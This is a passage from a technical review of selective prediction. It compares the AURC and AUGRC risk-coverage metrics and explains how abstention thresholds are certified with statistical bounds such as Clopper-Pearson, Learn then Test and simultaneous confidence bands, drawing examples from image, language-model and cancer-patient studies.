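AUGRC also has an exact relation to a common measure of ranking, AUROC_f. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Pick two cases at random. AUGRC is the probability that the first is wrong and ranks above the second, and this can happen in two ways. Both may be wrong, with the first ranked higher, which has probability ½(1 − acc)², where acc is the accuracy at full coverage. Or the first is wrong, the second is right, and the ranking has them in the wrong order. Adding the two probabilities gives

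AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f)·acc·(1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

The ten-case list has 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The ranking puts 5 of those pairs in the wrong order. The formula gives (5/21)(0.7)(0.3) + ½(0.3)², or 0.095, which matches the area under the list's joint-risk curve computed with the trapezoid rule. The table compares the two areas for other arrangements of three errors.

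| Ranks of the errors | Pairs in the wrong order | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10 (perfect) | 0 | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| 4, 8, 10 (ten-case list) | 5 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| 1, 8, 10 | 8 | 0.337 | 0.125 |
| 4, 6, 7 | 10 | 0.222 | 0.145 |
| Random order (on average) | 10.5 | 0.300 | 0.150 |

Moving the error at rank 4 to rank 1 more than doubles AURC and makes it worse than a random ranking's. The same move raises AUGRC by about a third, but it stays better than random. Errors at ranks 4, 6 and 7 put more pairs in the wrong order than errors at ranks 1, 8 and 10, yet give a lower AURC.

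Traub and colleagues count reversals like this one as a defect because they require a measure to improve whenever either the ranking or the accuracy improves and the other stays fixed. AURC fails that test, but the test depends on AUROC_f being the right measure of ranking, and AUROC_f treats a swap at the top of the list like a swap at the bottom. Moving any single error down the list also always lowers AURC, so the disagreement is about whether swaps near the top should count for more.

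SELE measures AUGRC. Its weight of r/n is the confidence percentile, so SELE equals the average joint risk over the sample, apart from a small difference in how SELE and AUGRC handle the steps between cases. This is why SELE didn't converge to AURC in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

When two scores are compared on the same answers, AUGRC adds nothing to AUROC_f, because the only other term in its formula is accuracy, which is the same for both. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, confirmed the formula to within 0.00001 on its own data, so it reports only AUROC_f. AUGRC is more useful for comparing systems that differ in both accuracy and ranking.

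### Should confident errors count for more?

The choice between the two areas affects published rankings. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six sets of images, and the top three scores changed on five of the six when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. The rankings under each measure were stable across 500 resampled versions of each test set, so the changes come mostly from the choice of measure and not from chance.

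On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one method had higher accuracy and a better AUROC_f than another, but a worse AURC. It ranked eighth of the 13 methods under AURC and third under AUGRC, while the other ranked fifth and seventh. The more accurate method made 446 errors, and four of them caused the first four peaks in its selective risk, at coverages up to about 27%. For both methods, the images behind the most confident errors were highly ambiguous or mislabeled, so the model may have been right in some of these cases.

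In a test set of 10,000 images, an error on the most confident case has a weight of 9.8 in AURC, as much as about 93 errors on cases ranked at 90% coverage. In AUGRC, the same error counts as much as 10 of those errors.

There is still a safety argument for the heavier weight. A cautious operator is likely to begin at low coverage, where the system handles only its most confident cases. Raising the threshold can remove other errors, but it can't remove an error on the top case without switching the system off. In the earlier example of a system that acts on 2% of cases and gets half of them wrong, the errors add 0.049 to AURC but only 0.010 to AUGRC. A modest improvement elsewhere in the ranking could outweigh that smaller increase, so AURC's larger penalty would be more useful to someone who plans to run the system at 2% coverage.

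But AURC's weights come from dividing by coverage and treating every coverage as equally likely, not from harm, so an error may get a large weight because the system was confident even if it does little damage. A fatal error may get a small weight because the system was unsure. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, add that the order among very confident cases is often not very meaningful. For a training objective, they average selective risk only over thresholds in the less confident part of the ranking, which caps the weight of every case above that part at the same value. Averaged over coverages from 60% to 100%, the ten-case list scores 0.216 whether its first error is at rank 4 or rank 1.

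The extra weight therefore makes sense if the system might really run at low coverage and someone has checked the labels of its most confident errors, which are usually few enough to check by hand. The loss should also account for how serious each error is. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) compared a single image classifier with the average of two classifiers on 917 images of cervical cells. The combined system had about half the AURC (0.0022 against 0.0045) and made fewer errors in total (25 against 31). But it missed 14 abnormal cells, compared with 10 for the single model, and AURC counted these misses the same as false alarms, even though a missed abnormality is more serious in screening.

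Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, account for the consequences of errors when measuring the area. They took 15,000 questions, half of which lack the information needed for an answer, and had language models judge which errors would have the worst consequences. A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses an amount that depends on the question, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. They then measure the area under the average score as coverage rises. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, against 61% for GPT-5, but its normalised area was slightly lower (0.730 against 0.735) because it refused fewer of the questions that called for refusal. The only confidence score in this main comparison was whether the model had answered or refused, so the results depend on a single operating point for each model and not on how well it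 ranks its answers. Any mistakes the judges made about the severity of errors also affect the results.

### When curves cross

If one curve lies below another at every coverage, its area is smaller and its system is the better choice at any coverage. When the curves cross, the choice depends on the operating point. For comparison, an invented system has the same 10% overall error rate as the smooth example. Its error rate is a constant 4% on its most confident 90% of cases and 64% on the rest.

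| | Smooth example | Flat-start system |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.033 | 0.043 |
| AUGRC | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | 2.5% | 4% |
| Selective risk at 90% coverage | 8.1% | 4% |
| Coverage at a 3% risk limit | 54.8% | 0% |
| Coverage at a 5% risk limit | 70.7% | 91.5% |

The curves cross at about 63% coverage, and no single area can suit both an operator with a 5% limit and one with a 3% limit. The smooth example has the smaller AURC, but it makes twice as many errors at 90% coverage. Choosing by AURC would lose the operator with the 5% limit about 21 percentage points of coverage. Choosing by AUGRC would help that operator, but the one with the 3% limit would be unable to automate anything.

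*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) overlooks this when it describes a policy with a low area as "consistently safe regardless of the chosen coverage threshold". A low AURC does limit the selective risk at any one coverage, but only loosely. Joint risk never falls as coverage rises, so the part of the area to the right of coverage c is at least J(c)·ln(1/c). It follows that

R(c) ≤ AURC / (c · ln(1/c)).

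The AURC limits selective risk most tightly at 37% coverage, where the risk can be up to 2.7 times the AURC. At 90% coverage, the risk can be more than ten times the AURC, so an AURC of 0.033 would be compatible with an error rate of about 35%.

Reversals also occur in real comparisons. *One Score, Two Decisions* compared the raw score and the margin from the same predictor. On one task, matching biomedical terms to database entries with a standard keyword search, the margin had the better area under the curve, but the raw score was ahead by 8.2 percentage points at the 10% operating point. This example shows that the two kinds of comparison can disagree, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance, so it doesn't establish which score is better.

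### Reporting points and ranges

Many papers now report a few points on the curve alongside the area under it. *ShiftGuard* gives the selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage, and Abdaljalil and colleagues give it at 80% and 90%. Risk at fixed coverage suits an organisation whose staff can review, say, one case in five. Coverage at fixed risk suits one that has to meet a limit on errors, and it directly shows how much work the system would take over. However, a small change in the limit can change the coverage abruptly. In the ten-case list, raising the limit from 14% to 15% raises the allowed coverage from 30% to 70%.

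Both figures can look better than the deployed system if researchers choose the threshold on the same cases they use to report the result. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore pairs the excess AURC with a check on the threshold. Researchers tune a threshold for each of a range of target risks, then average the distances between the targets and the selective risks on the test set. Because the average ignores direction, a system whose risk is two points below the target scores the same as one whose risk is two points above it.

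An operator who knows the likely range of coverage but not the exact point can use a partial area as a compromise. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC when some coverages are clearly irrelevant. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* describes an area that stops at the coverage equal to the model's accuracy, where a perfect ranking would have accepted every correct answer. For the ten-case list, that point is 70%, and the average selective risk up to it is 0.109.

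The coverage range has to be stated, because it can change both the values and the conclusions. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier claim about language models solving maths problems, that a simple flag showing whether the model's uncertainty fell at every reasoning step beat other low-compute confidence scores. The earlier work hadn't documented its range. Part of its results suggested that the area stopped at 73.7% coverage, but it gave the perfect ranking an area of 0.068. At the reported accuracy of 63%, a perfect ranking would score about 0.01 over that range and about 0.08 over the full curve, so neither range matches the reported area. The reproduction calculated the area over both ranges, and the general claim failed each time. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the flag beat the other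 scores only over the shorter range.

The rule for calculating the area also affects the result when the sample is small. The mean of the ten selective risks in the ten-case list is 0.153. Joining the points with straight lines from 10% to 100% coverage gives an area of 0.138, and dividing that by the width of the range, 0.9, gives 0.154. Albzour and Lam use this last rule, but with about 183 test images at a time, the division raises their values by only about half a percent.

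Pooling made a much larger difference in their study. They used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the images into five parts and testing each model on one part after training it on the other four. They could then average the five areas or pool all the test results into one curve.

| | Average of five areas | Area of the pooled curve |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
| Combined system | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |

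Pooling increases the combined system's advantage from about half to 72%. Pooling ranks confidences from five separately trained and rescaled models against each other, so an overconfident model's error can rank above the other models' correct answers. Albzour and Lam base their statistical tests on the separate areas for this reason.

Their most striking figure does come from the pooled curves. The combined system reaches 72.8% coverage before its first error, compared with only 18.3% for the single model. The single model's figure depends on one image out of 917. By the weight formula, that error also adds about 0.0019 to the pooled area, roughly a quarter of the total.

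## How is a threshold certified when the risk limit is fixed in advance?

A developer who has to keep selective risk below a fixed limit usually uses the calibration set to calculate an upper confidence bound on the true risk, and lets the system act only if that bound is within the limit.

### A bound for one threshold

When a developer picks a single threshold before looking at any calibration labels, the denominator of the selective risk, the number of accepted cases, still changes from sample to sample. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) handles this by sorting the calibration cases into three groups: deferred, accepted and right, and accepted and wrong. Given that k cases are accepted, the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution with k trials and error probability R, the true selective risk. A bound that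 holds for every k therefore also holds overall.

If e of the k accepted cases are errors, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(k, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ᵏ⁻ʲ = δ.

The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors if the true risk were b. If the true risk were above b, that probability would be below δ. The bound b is at most α exactly when the p-value is at most δ, so the two calculations always lead to the same decision.

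At 70% coverage, the ten-case list has one error among seven accepted cases, a measured risk of 14.3%. With δ at 10%, the upper bound on the true risk is 45%, more than three times the measured risk. With ten errors among 70 accepted cases, the measured risk would be the same, but the bound would fall to about 21%.

With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ᵏ = δ, and the threshold passes if

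k ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

Certifying a 1% risk at δ = 5% therefore takes 299 accepted cases with no errors. One error raises the number to 473, and two raise it to 628. Deferred cases don't count, so a system that accepts half of its cases needs about 600 labelled cases to reach 299.

Looser bounds need far more data. Hoeffding's inequality, a common choice, uses only the fact that each loss lies between 0 and 1. Zhou and Wang (2026) point out in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* that with no errors it requires ln(1/δ)/(2α²) accepted cases. For the same 1% limit, that is 14,979 instead of 299. In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, Basu (2026) compared nine families of bounds and found that the Hoeffding-type ones couldn't certify any limit below 20% on a dataset with 134 calibration cases.

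The binomial bound only works for losses that are either 0 or 1. Betting bounds also handle losses in between, by tracking the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that the risk is below a given value. They are more general and only slightly looser. In one of Zhou and Wang's simulations, the betting bound certified 49.4% coverage, compared with 54.5% for the binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound and none for Hoeffding's.

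### A search with guaranteed risk

Developers have to search for the loosest threshold that meets the limit. Zhou and Wang tested the simplest search, which takes the largest coverage at which the measured calibration risk is within the limit. With 200 calibration cases and a 5% limit, the risk on new data exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of their simulated trials, depending on the overall error rate.

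This search favours thresholds whose measured risk is low by chance. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes the same problem for any setting that developers tune by picking the best measured result. Using a valid bound at each threshold only partly solves the problem. If a developer ran 20 independent tests on unsafe settings, each with a 10% chance of a wrong pass, the chance of at least one wrong pass would be 88%. Thresholds tested on one calibration set share most of their cases, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be well above 10%.

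Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, keep the number of tests small by using a binary search. Given m calibration cases, a risk limit and δ, their method works as follows:

1. Sort the cases by confidence and take the whole list as the search range.
2. Set the threshold at the confidence of the case in the middle of the range.
3. Count the errors among the cases at or above the threshold, and calculate the Clopper–Pearson bound with δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of δ.
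4. If the bound is below the limit, continue in the half of the range with lower thresholds, which admit more cases. Otherwise, continue in the half with higher thresholds.
5. After ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

With 5,000 cases there are 13 rounds, so each bound is allowed a failure probability of δ/13, which keeps the chance that any of them fails to at most δ. The bound for the last threshold may exceed the risk limit, so the user still has to check it.

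Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search chooses it using earlier results on the same data. This should matter little if selective risk rises steadily with coverage, because the search can then try only about one unsafe threshold per round before its first mistake, and splitting δ between the rounds allows for that many. This reasoning does not apply if the curve has dips.

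One test of the method used a CIFAR-10 image classifier, about 5,000 calibration images and a δ of 0.1%. With a 1% risk limit, the system accepted 78.6% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. With a 5% limit, it accepted 96% and misclassified 4.9% of those.

However, the published bounds are too tight for the stated δ. At the 1% limit, the system accepted about 3,911 calibration images and made about 31 errors, and the paper gives a bound of 0.99%. A system with a true risk of 0.99% would make 31 or fewer errors about 12% of the time, far more than the 0.1% that δ allows. Solving the binomial equation with δ/13 gives a bound of about 1.5%, so this threshold shouldn't have passed. The classifier ranked its answers well on the test set, but the results don't support a 99.9% guarantee at these coverages.

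### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn the search into a list of hypothesis tests. The developer first writes down N candidate settings, λ₁ to λ_N, without using the calibration data. For each one, the null hypothesis is that the setting is unsafe:

Hⱼ: R(λⱼ) > α.

The developer calculates a p-value for each hypothesis and uses a multiple-testing procedure to choose which to reject. Rejecting Hⱼ certifies the setting λⱼ. The procedure must keep the family-wise error rate, the probability of certifying at least one unsafe setting, at or below δ.

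The guarantee covers every certified setting at once, so the developer can pick the one with the highest coverage without fresh data. A setting can combine several adjustable parameters. The method still works if the risk rises and falls as they change, including when the risk-coverage curve has dips.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe several multiple-testing procedures. With N settings, the Bonferroni correction certifies each one whose p-value is at most δ/N. This is valid even if the tests are dependent, because each unsafe setting has at most a δ/N chance of being certified, and these chances add up to at most δ. Fixed-sequence testing orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, usually from strictest to loosest, then tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. It needs no correction because certifying any unsafe setting requires certifying the first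 unsafe one in the order, which has probability at most δ.

Suppose a developer has 500 calibration cases for the smooth example, with α at 5% and δ at 10%, and the error counts are close to what the true curve predicts.

| Coverage | Accepted | Errors | Measured risk | p-value | Bonferroni (≤ 0.02) | Fixed sequence (≤ 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0.006 | pass | pass |
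| 40% | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.009 | pass | pass |
| 50% | 250 | 6 | 2.4% | 0.031 | fail | pass |
| 60% | 300 | 11 | 3.7% | 0.18 | fail | fail |
| 70% | 350 | 17 | 4.9% | about 0.5 | fail | not tested |

Bonferroni certifies up to 40% coverage and the fixed sequence up to 50%. All five thresholds meet the limit, since the true risk stays within it up to 70.7% coverage, so the operator loses 20 to 30 points of coverage for lack of data. If 5,000 cases showed the true error rates, both procedures would certify 60%. Neither would be likely to certify 70%, because the true risk there, 4.9%, is too close to the limit.

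The fixed sequence did better here, but it depends on a good starting point. If the developer had put an even stricter threshold first, at 8% coverage, the system would have accepted only 40 cases. Even with no errors, the p-value would have been 0.95⁴⁰, or 0.13, so the sequence would have stopped immediately and certified nothing. Bonferroni would have been almost unaffected. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting from several points in the order and dividing δ among them.

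In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) instead starts the sequence at a threshold that should accept enough cases to have a chance of passing. Balaji tested this on seven small language models solving school maths problems, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. The risk limit was three quarters of each model's overall error rate. Average coverage was 5% with a Bonferroni correction over up to 20 thresholds, and 16% with the new starting point.

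With a Bonferroni correction, the number of accepted cases needed grows slowly with the number of settings tested. If no errors are observed, certifying a 1% risk at δ = 5% takes 299 accepted cases for one threshold and 597 for 20 thresholds. Developers can avoid the correction by choosing a threshold on one set of labelled cases and testing only that threshold on another, as *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does in one version of its method. This leaves fewer labels for the test and no second choice if the threshold fails.

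*ShiftGuard* shows what a large correction costs in practice. It uses Clopper–Pearson bounds with a Bonferroni correction over 315 combinations of confidence score, threshold and calibration size, and δ at 5%. The classifier gets 7.1% of all test images wrong. Using entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, the system could accept the following shares of test images at a 5% limit:

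| Calibration images | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% |
| 500 | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% |

With 1,000 calibration images, 2.05% of the accepted test answers were wrong, compared with the limit of 5%. Much of this gap is the margin that the guarantee requires, though the grid of 21 thresholds per score also made it hard to get close to the limit.

### Certifying usefulness along with risk

A system can meet any risk limit by accepting almost nothing, so a risk certificate alone doesn't show that the system is worth running. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, certify three quantities together. With probability at least 1 − δ, selective risk is at most α, the acceptance rate (coverage) is at least a chosen floor π, and utility is at least a calculated lower bound. They define utility as

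U = E[A·v − c·(1 − A)],

where A is 1 if the system acts and 0 if it defers, v is the value of an accepted answer and c is the cost of a deferral. The value v is never negative in their setup, so the main protection against harmful answers is the risk limit.

The method splits the data into three parts. The first trains the model, the second fixes the list of settings, and the third, used only once, certifies those settings. Among the settings that meet the risk and acceptance requirements, the method chooses the one with the highest lower bound on utility.

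Yu and Liu bound the risk R using Z = A·(L − α), where A is 1 for accepted cases and 0 for deferred ones, L is the loss, and α is the risk limit. The average of Z is π(R − α), where π is the acceptance rate, so it is zero or negative exactly when the setting is safe. Dividing the margin of error on this average by π gives the margin on R. Hoeffding's inequality gives the average a margin proportional to 1/√n however few cases the system accepts, so the margin on R is proportional to 1/(π√n). Yu and Liu instead use a bound that accounts for the variance of Z, which is at most roughly proportional to π because Z is zero for every deferred case. The main term of their bound is proportional to √(π/n), which makes the main term of the margin on R proportional to 1/√(πn).

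The dependence on the acceptance floor π therefore falls from 1/π to 1/√π. At an acceptance rate of 4%, the factor drops from 25 to 5. The 1/π factor comes from a Hoeffding bound on the ratio, which is a weak baseline when losses are either 0 or 1. In that case, Clopper–Pearson already achieves 1/√π because it uses only the accepted cases.

The practical gains were uneven. On COCO, a dataset for labelling every pixel in a photograph, the joint certificate widened the range of certifiable acceptance rates by 22 percentage points compared with a Hoeffding-based method. On ADE20K, a similar dataset, the Hoeffding-based method did better. On ImageNet, Yu and Liu report risk margins 50 to 300 times narrower than the standard Hoeffding baseline's, but that baseline couldn't certify anything at the chosen acceptance floor. The improvement was about tenfold over a baseline that could, and it disappeared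 at the highest acceptance rates.

### Vacuous certificates

A mathematically valid certificate can still be uninformative to the operator. This happens when the sample is so small that no result could pass. In *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction* (2026), certifying a limit of 0.1 on the average squared error required at least 282 calibration cases, even for a predictor that made no errors, but there were only 256. The opposite problem is a limit above the system's overall error rate, such as the 10% limit that *ShiftGuard* also tried, which the system would meet even if it accepted every answer.

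Dependence between cases makes the data requirement much larger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, train a language model with an automatic checker that sometimes makes mistakes. For each proposed training update, a policy decides whether to apply it, discard it or pay for a second check. The second checks share one budget, so earlier decisions affect later ones and the binomial bound doesn't apply. With N candidate policies and n calibration records, a policy passes on risk only if

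coverage × (limit − measured risk) ≥ √(ln(3N/δ)/(2n)).

In their main experiment, the limit on harmful updates was 8%. The policy applied 41.25% of the updates, and 6.97% of those were harmful. A calibration sample with the same figures would need about 94,000 records to pass, even if only one policy were tested and δ were 10%. If the decisions were independent, an exact binomial test would need roughly 3,000. When no policy passes, their procedure discards every update.

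Balaji points out another weakness, which affects certificates that procedures rarely issue. The failure probability δ is a share of all calibration samples, including those that produce no certificate. An operator only ever acts on the certificates that a procedure issues, and for those the guarantee is weaker:

P(risk above α, given that a certificate is issued) ≤ δ / P(a certificate is issued).

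For example, a procedure that ignores the data and certifies an unsafe system at random 10% of the time would be valid at δ = 10%, even though all its certificates would be wrong.

An ordinary procedure can have a low overall failure rate even when most of the certificates it issues are wrong. In one of Balaji's simulations, the overall error rate was 22%, the risk limit was half that, and there were 78 calibration cases. The Bonferroni procedure issued a certificate in only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those certificates were wrong, so the overall failure rate was below 0.3%. Most of the failures were mild, though. In nearly all of the simulated settings, the median true risk in failing samples was 4% to 12% above the limit in relative terms, so with a 10% limit, the true risk would typically have been 10.4% to 11.2%.

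This is a selection effect, because a weak system passes only when its calibration sample is unusually clean. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a study of choosing safe training data for reinforcement learning, found that the effect also biases estimates, made from the same sample, of the chance that a certified data selection exceeds the risk limit. Those estimates averaged 4%, when the actual chance was 43%. The study proposes using the same calibration labels to estimate how often the procedure would issue a certificate, and reporting δ divided by a cautious version of that estimate.

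### What the guarantee covers

A certificate limits the average risk over future accepted cases from the same population as the calibration set, so the risk for a particular case or a group of similar cases can exceed the limit. Zhou and Wang certified a detector of AI-generated images at a 20% limit and then looked at the results for each image generator separately. The detector accepted at most 2% of fakes from BigGAN and GLIDE as real, but between 23% and 30% of those from Midjourney and VQDM.

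The guarantee can fail when the mix of groups changes. Zhou and Wang repeatedly held out three of the seven generators from calibration and tested on them. With a 20% limit, risk exceeded the limit in every run that held out all three of the hardest generators, and in no run that held out at most one of them. Setting a separate threshold for each group and using the strictest one removed these failures, but in a simulation with a 10% limit it cut coverage from 62% to 2%.

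Moving a threshold to a new task is riskier still. Balaji applied thresholds calibrated on school maths to other question sets. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the limit in 40 of the 45 comparisons where the new task was harder than the limit allowed for, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. An adversary who chooses the inputs deliberately breaks the same assumption.

Some guarantees with similar names limit a different quantity. Conformal risk control usually limits the expected loss over all cases, averaged over possible calibration sets, and has no δ. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, used it to decide which answers to difficult maths problems a language model should submit, with a 6.5% limit on joint risk. On one test set, the model submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of all problems, within the limit. But it submitted answers to only about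 22% of the problems, so about 26% of the submitted answers were wrong. A user who read the limit as one on selective risk would expect far fewer errors among them.

Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, apply the same kind of guarantee to the accepted cases only. For a 1% limit, their method needs as few as 99 accepted calibration cases, compared with 299 for a Clopper–Pearson certificate at δ = 5%. It needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker: it limits the average risk across possible calibration samples, so high risk from one sample can be offset by low risk from another. An organisation that calibrates once and then runs the system for a year has only one sample, so its risk could be above the limit for the whole year.

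### When no threshold passes

Learn then Test returns an empty list if no setting passes. In that case, *ShiftGuard* reports "not certified" and defers every image. With 250 calibration images, this happened for two of its five confidence scores at the 5% limit. The selective risk is then undefined, not zero, because the system acts on no cases from which to calculate an error rate.

A threshold that fails certification may still be safe, as those at 60% and 70% coverage were in the smooth example. More labelled cases would help certify such thresholds, but they would help much less if the confidence score ranks errors badly, and they can't raise coverage above the limit set by the abstention floor. Balaji suggests simulating the procedure before collecting any calibration labels, using the score's ranking quality on the training data. The simulations predicted how often the procedure would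 certify a threshold with an average error of 10 percentage points, but they were good at identifying which models and scores were most likely to get a certificate.

Developers may also be tempted to relax the risk limit α after a failure. This is statistically valid with Bonferroni-corrected bounds, because they all hold simultaneously and don't depend on α. *ShiftGuard* used one set of bounds for both its 5% and 10% limits. A fixed sequence stops at a point that depends on α, so its δ applies only to the limit the developer chose beforehand.

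## Can the operating point be chosen after looking at the whole curve?

An operator rarely knows the right risk limit α before seeing how much coverage each limit allows. The operator can look for a good trade-off on the calibration curve and then choose α if the developer has bounds that hold at every threshold at once, which statisticians call a simultaneous confidence band. Bounds that are valid for only one threshold at a time fail more often than their stated error rate when operators use them this way.

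### How looking first breaks the guarantee

Suppose a procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying an unsafe threshold for any risk limit fixed in advance. This guarantee applies separately to a 3% limit and a 5% limit, and the procedure may fail on different calibration samples for each. An operator who tries both limits and keeps the more attractive result can therefore choose an unsafe threshold in up to 20% of samples, and each additional limit tried can increase that percentage.

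If the threshold is already fixed, the developer can safely choose α after looking at the curve by calculating the upper bound for that threshold and using it as the limit. Problems arise when the developer also uses the same data to choose the threshold.

In *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*, Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024) measured the damage on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. A neural network scores each photograph for 80 kinds of object and reports those that score above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff reduces the false-negative rate, the share of objects present that the network misses, but raises the false-positive rate, the share of absent objects that it reports.

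In their example, an analyst takes a few hundred calibration photographs and picks the cutoff with the smallest sum of the two measured rates. The analyst then sets α to an upper bound on the false-negative rate at that cutoff, calculated with a betting bound that is valid for a cutoff fixed in advance. The bound should fail with probability 10%. In 20,000 simulated runs, the false-negative rate on held-out photographs, taken as the true rate, exceeded the bound 14% of the time, both with 300 calibration photographs and with 500.

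When the measured false-negative rate at some cutoff is low by chance, the sum is low there too, so the rule tends to choose that cutoff and the bound starts from an estimate that is too low. The four extra failures per hundred came from a mild rule, which balanced two rates and never searched for a low bound. Someone who compares the bounds themselves and takes the most favourable can cause more failures, as a cancer study described below found.

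### A band that covers every threshold

Let L(t) be the true risk at threshold t and L⁺(t) an upper bound calculated from the calibration set. The bounds form a simultaneous band if

P(L(t) ≤ L⁺(t) for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

Whenever the statement in brackets is true, it holds at whichever threshold t the operator picks, for any reason. The operator can then set α = L⁺(t). Nobody has to write down a rule for choosing t, so a committee can choose it by discussing the chart and change its choice any number of times.

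Nguyen and colleagues proved a simple band for losses between 0 and 1 that are monotone, meaning that on any given case the loss only ever moves one way as the threshold moves one way. With L̂(t) for the measured risk on n calibration cases, their band is

L(t) ≤ L̂(t) + √(ln(e/δ)/(2n)) for every t, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here e is the usual constant, about 2.718. With 500 cases and δ at 10%, the margin is 5.7 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality gives 4.8 points for one preset threshold, and 9.2 with a Bonferroni correction over 500 thresholds. The Bonferroni margin is larger because it counts every threshold as a separate chance of error and doesn't use monotonicity. If the measured curve is accurate at two neighbouring thresholds, monotonicity means the true risk between them must lie between two known values, so it has little room to differ from the measured curve there.

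When every loss is either 0 or 1, an older result by Pascal Massart removes the e from the formula for any δ up to 50%. The margin for the whole curve then equals Hoeffding's margin for a single threshold. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) applies bands of this kind to prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to include the right one with a stated probability. If the 95% sets for a yes-or-no question mostly contain both answers, an analyst may prefer 80% sets. A simultaneous band lets the analyst switch after seeing the sets and still have a valid guarantee.

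Both formulas allow for the worst possible variability, so the bands are wide when errors are rare. The bootstrap version estimates the variability from the data. The developer draws n cases with replacement from the calibration set, recomputes the whole curve, and records the largest amount by which the new curve falls below the original at any threshold. After 1,000 draws, the developer takes the amount that only a share δ of the draws exceed and adds it to the measured curve. This guarantee is only approximate, but it becomes exact as the sample grows. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the bootstrap bands were valid at moderate sample sizes, while the formula's band was extremely conservative.

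An operator who would never accept a false-negative rate above 10% doesn't need protection over the whole curve. The restricted version of the bootstrap uses this, splitting δ = 10% into 1% and 9%:

1. With the 1%, bootstrap a two-sided margin m that covers the entire curve.
2. Keep every threshold whose measured risk is at most 10% + 2m.
3. With the 9%, bootstrap an upper bound over those thresholds only.

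The bound holds at every threshold with a measured risk of 10% or less. The second step keeps some extra thresholds because the operator's range itself depends on the data, and a threshold's measured risk can fall below 10% by chance. On MS-COCO with 500 photographs, allowing the analyst to choose late put the bound only about one percentage point above the invalid one on average.

### What the band costs in a cancer study

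In *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, Sesia and Svetnik (2025) looked for patients who could safely receive less intensive care. A model predicts each patient's chance of avoiding an adverse event for a set period, such as three months, and doctors select the patients whose chance is above a threshold. The share of patients selected is the coverage, and the event rate among them is the selective risk. Sesia and Svetnik wanted to keep this risk at or below 10%.

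The experiments used the records of 7,000 people with advanced lung cancer. One set of tests simulated the event times so that the true risk could be checked. Each test used 1,000 calibration patients, 200 candidate thresholds and a δ of 10%. Picking the loosest threshold whose own upper bound was within the limit gave a true event rate above 10% in about 19% of samples at the three-month horizon, though with 100 repetitions that figure could easily be off by several points. A uniform band and the fixed-sequence form of Learn then Test both kept the failure rate within the 10% allowed by δ.

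The band adds a multiple of the standard error to the measured risk at each threshold. For a single threshold at δ = 10%, the multiple is 1.28, and a Bonferroni correction over 200 thresholds raises it to 3.29. Sesia and Svetnik considered this correction too conservative and used a Gaussian multiplier bootstrap instead. In each of 1,000 rounds, the bootstrap multiplies each patient's contribution to the estimates by a random draw from a normal distribution and computes the resulting deviations at all 200 thresholds together. The band only has to allow for the largest of these deviations. Neighbouring thresholds select nearly the same patients, so their deviations rise and fall together, and the largest is usually smaller than it would be if the thresholds were unrelated.

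With the real event times, the three methods selected the following numbers of patients out of 1,000, averaged over 100 random splits of the data:

| Horizon | Separate bounds (no valid guarantee) | Fixed sequence | Uniform band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 788 | 740 | 705 |
| 3 months | 446 | 346 | 195 |
| 6 months | 76 | 17 | 9 |
| 9 months | 5 | 0 | 2 |

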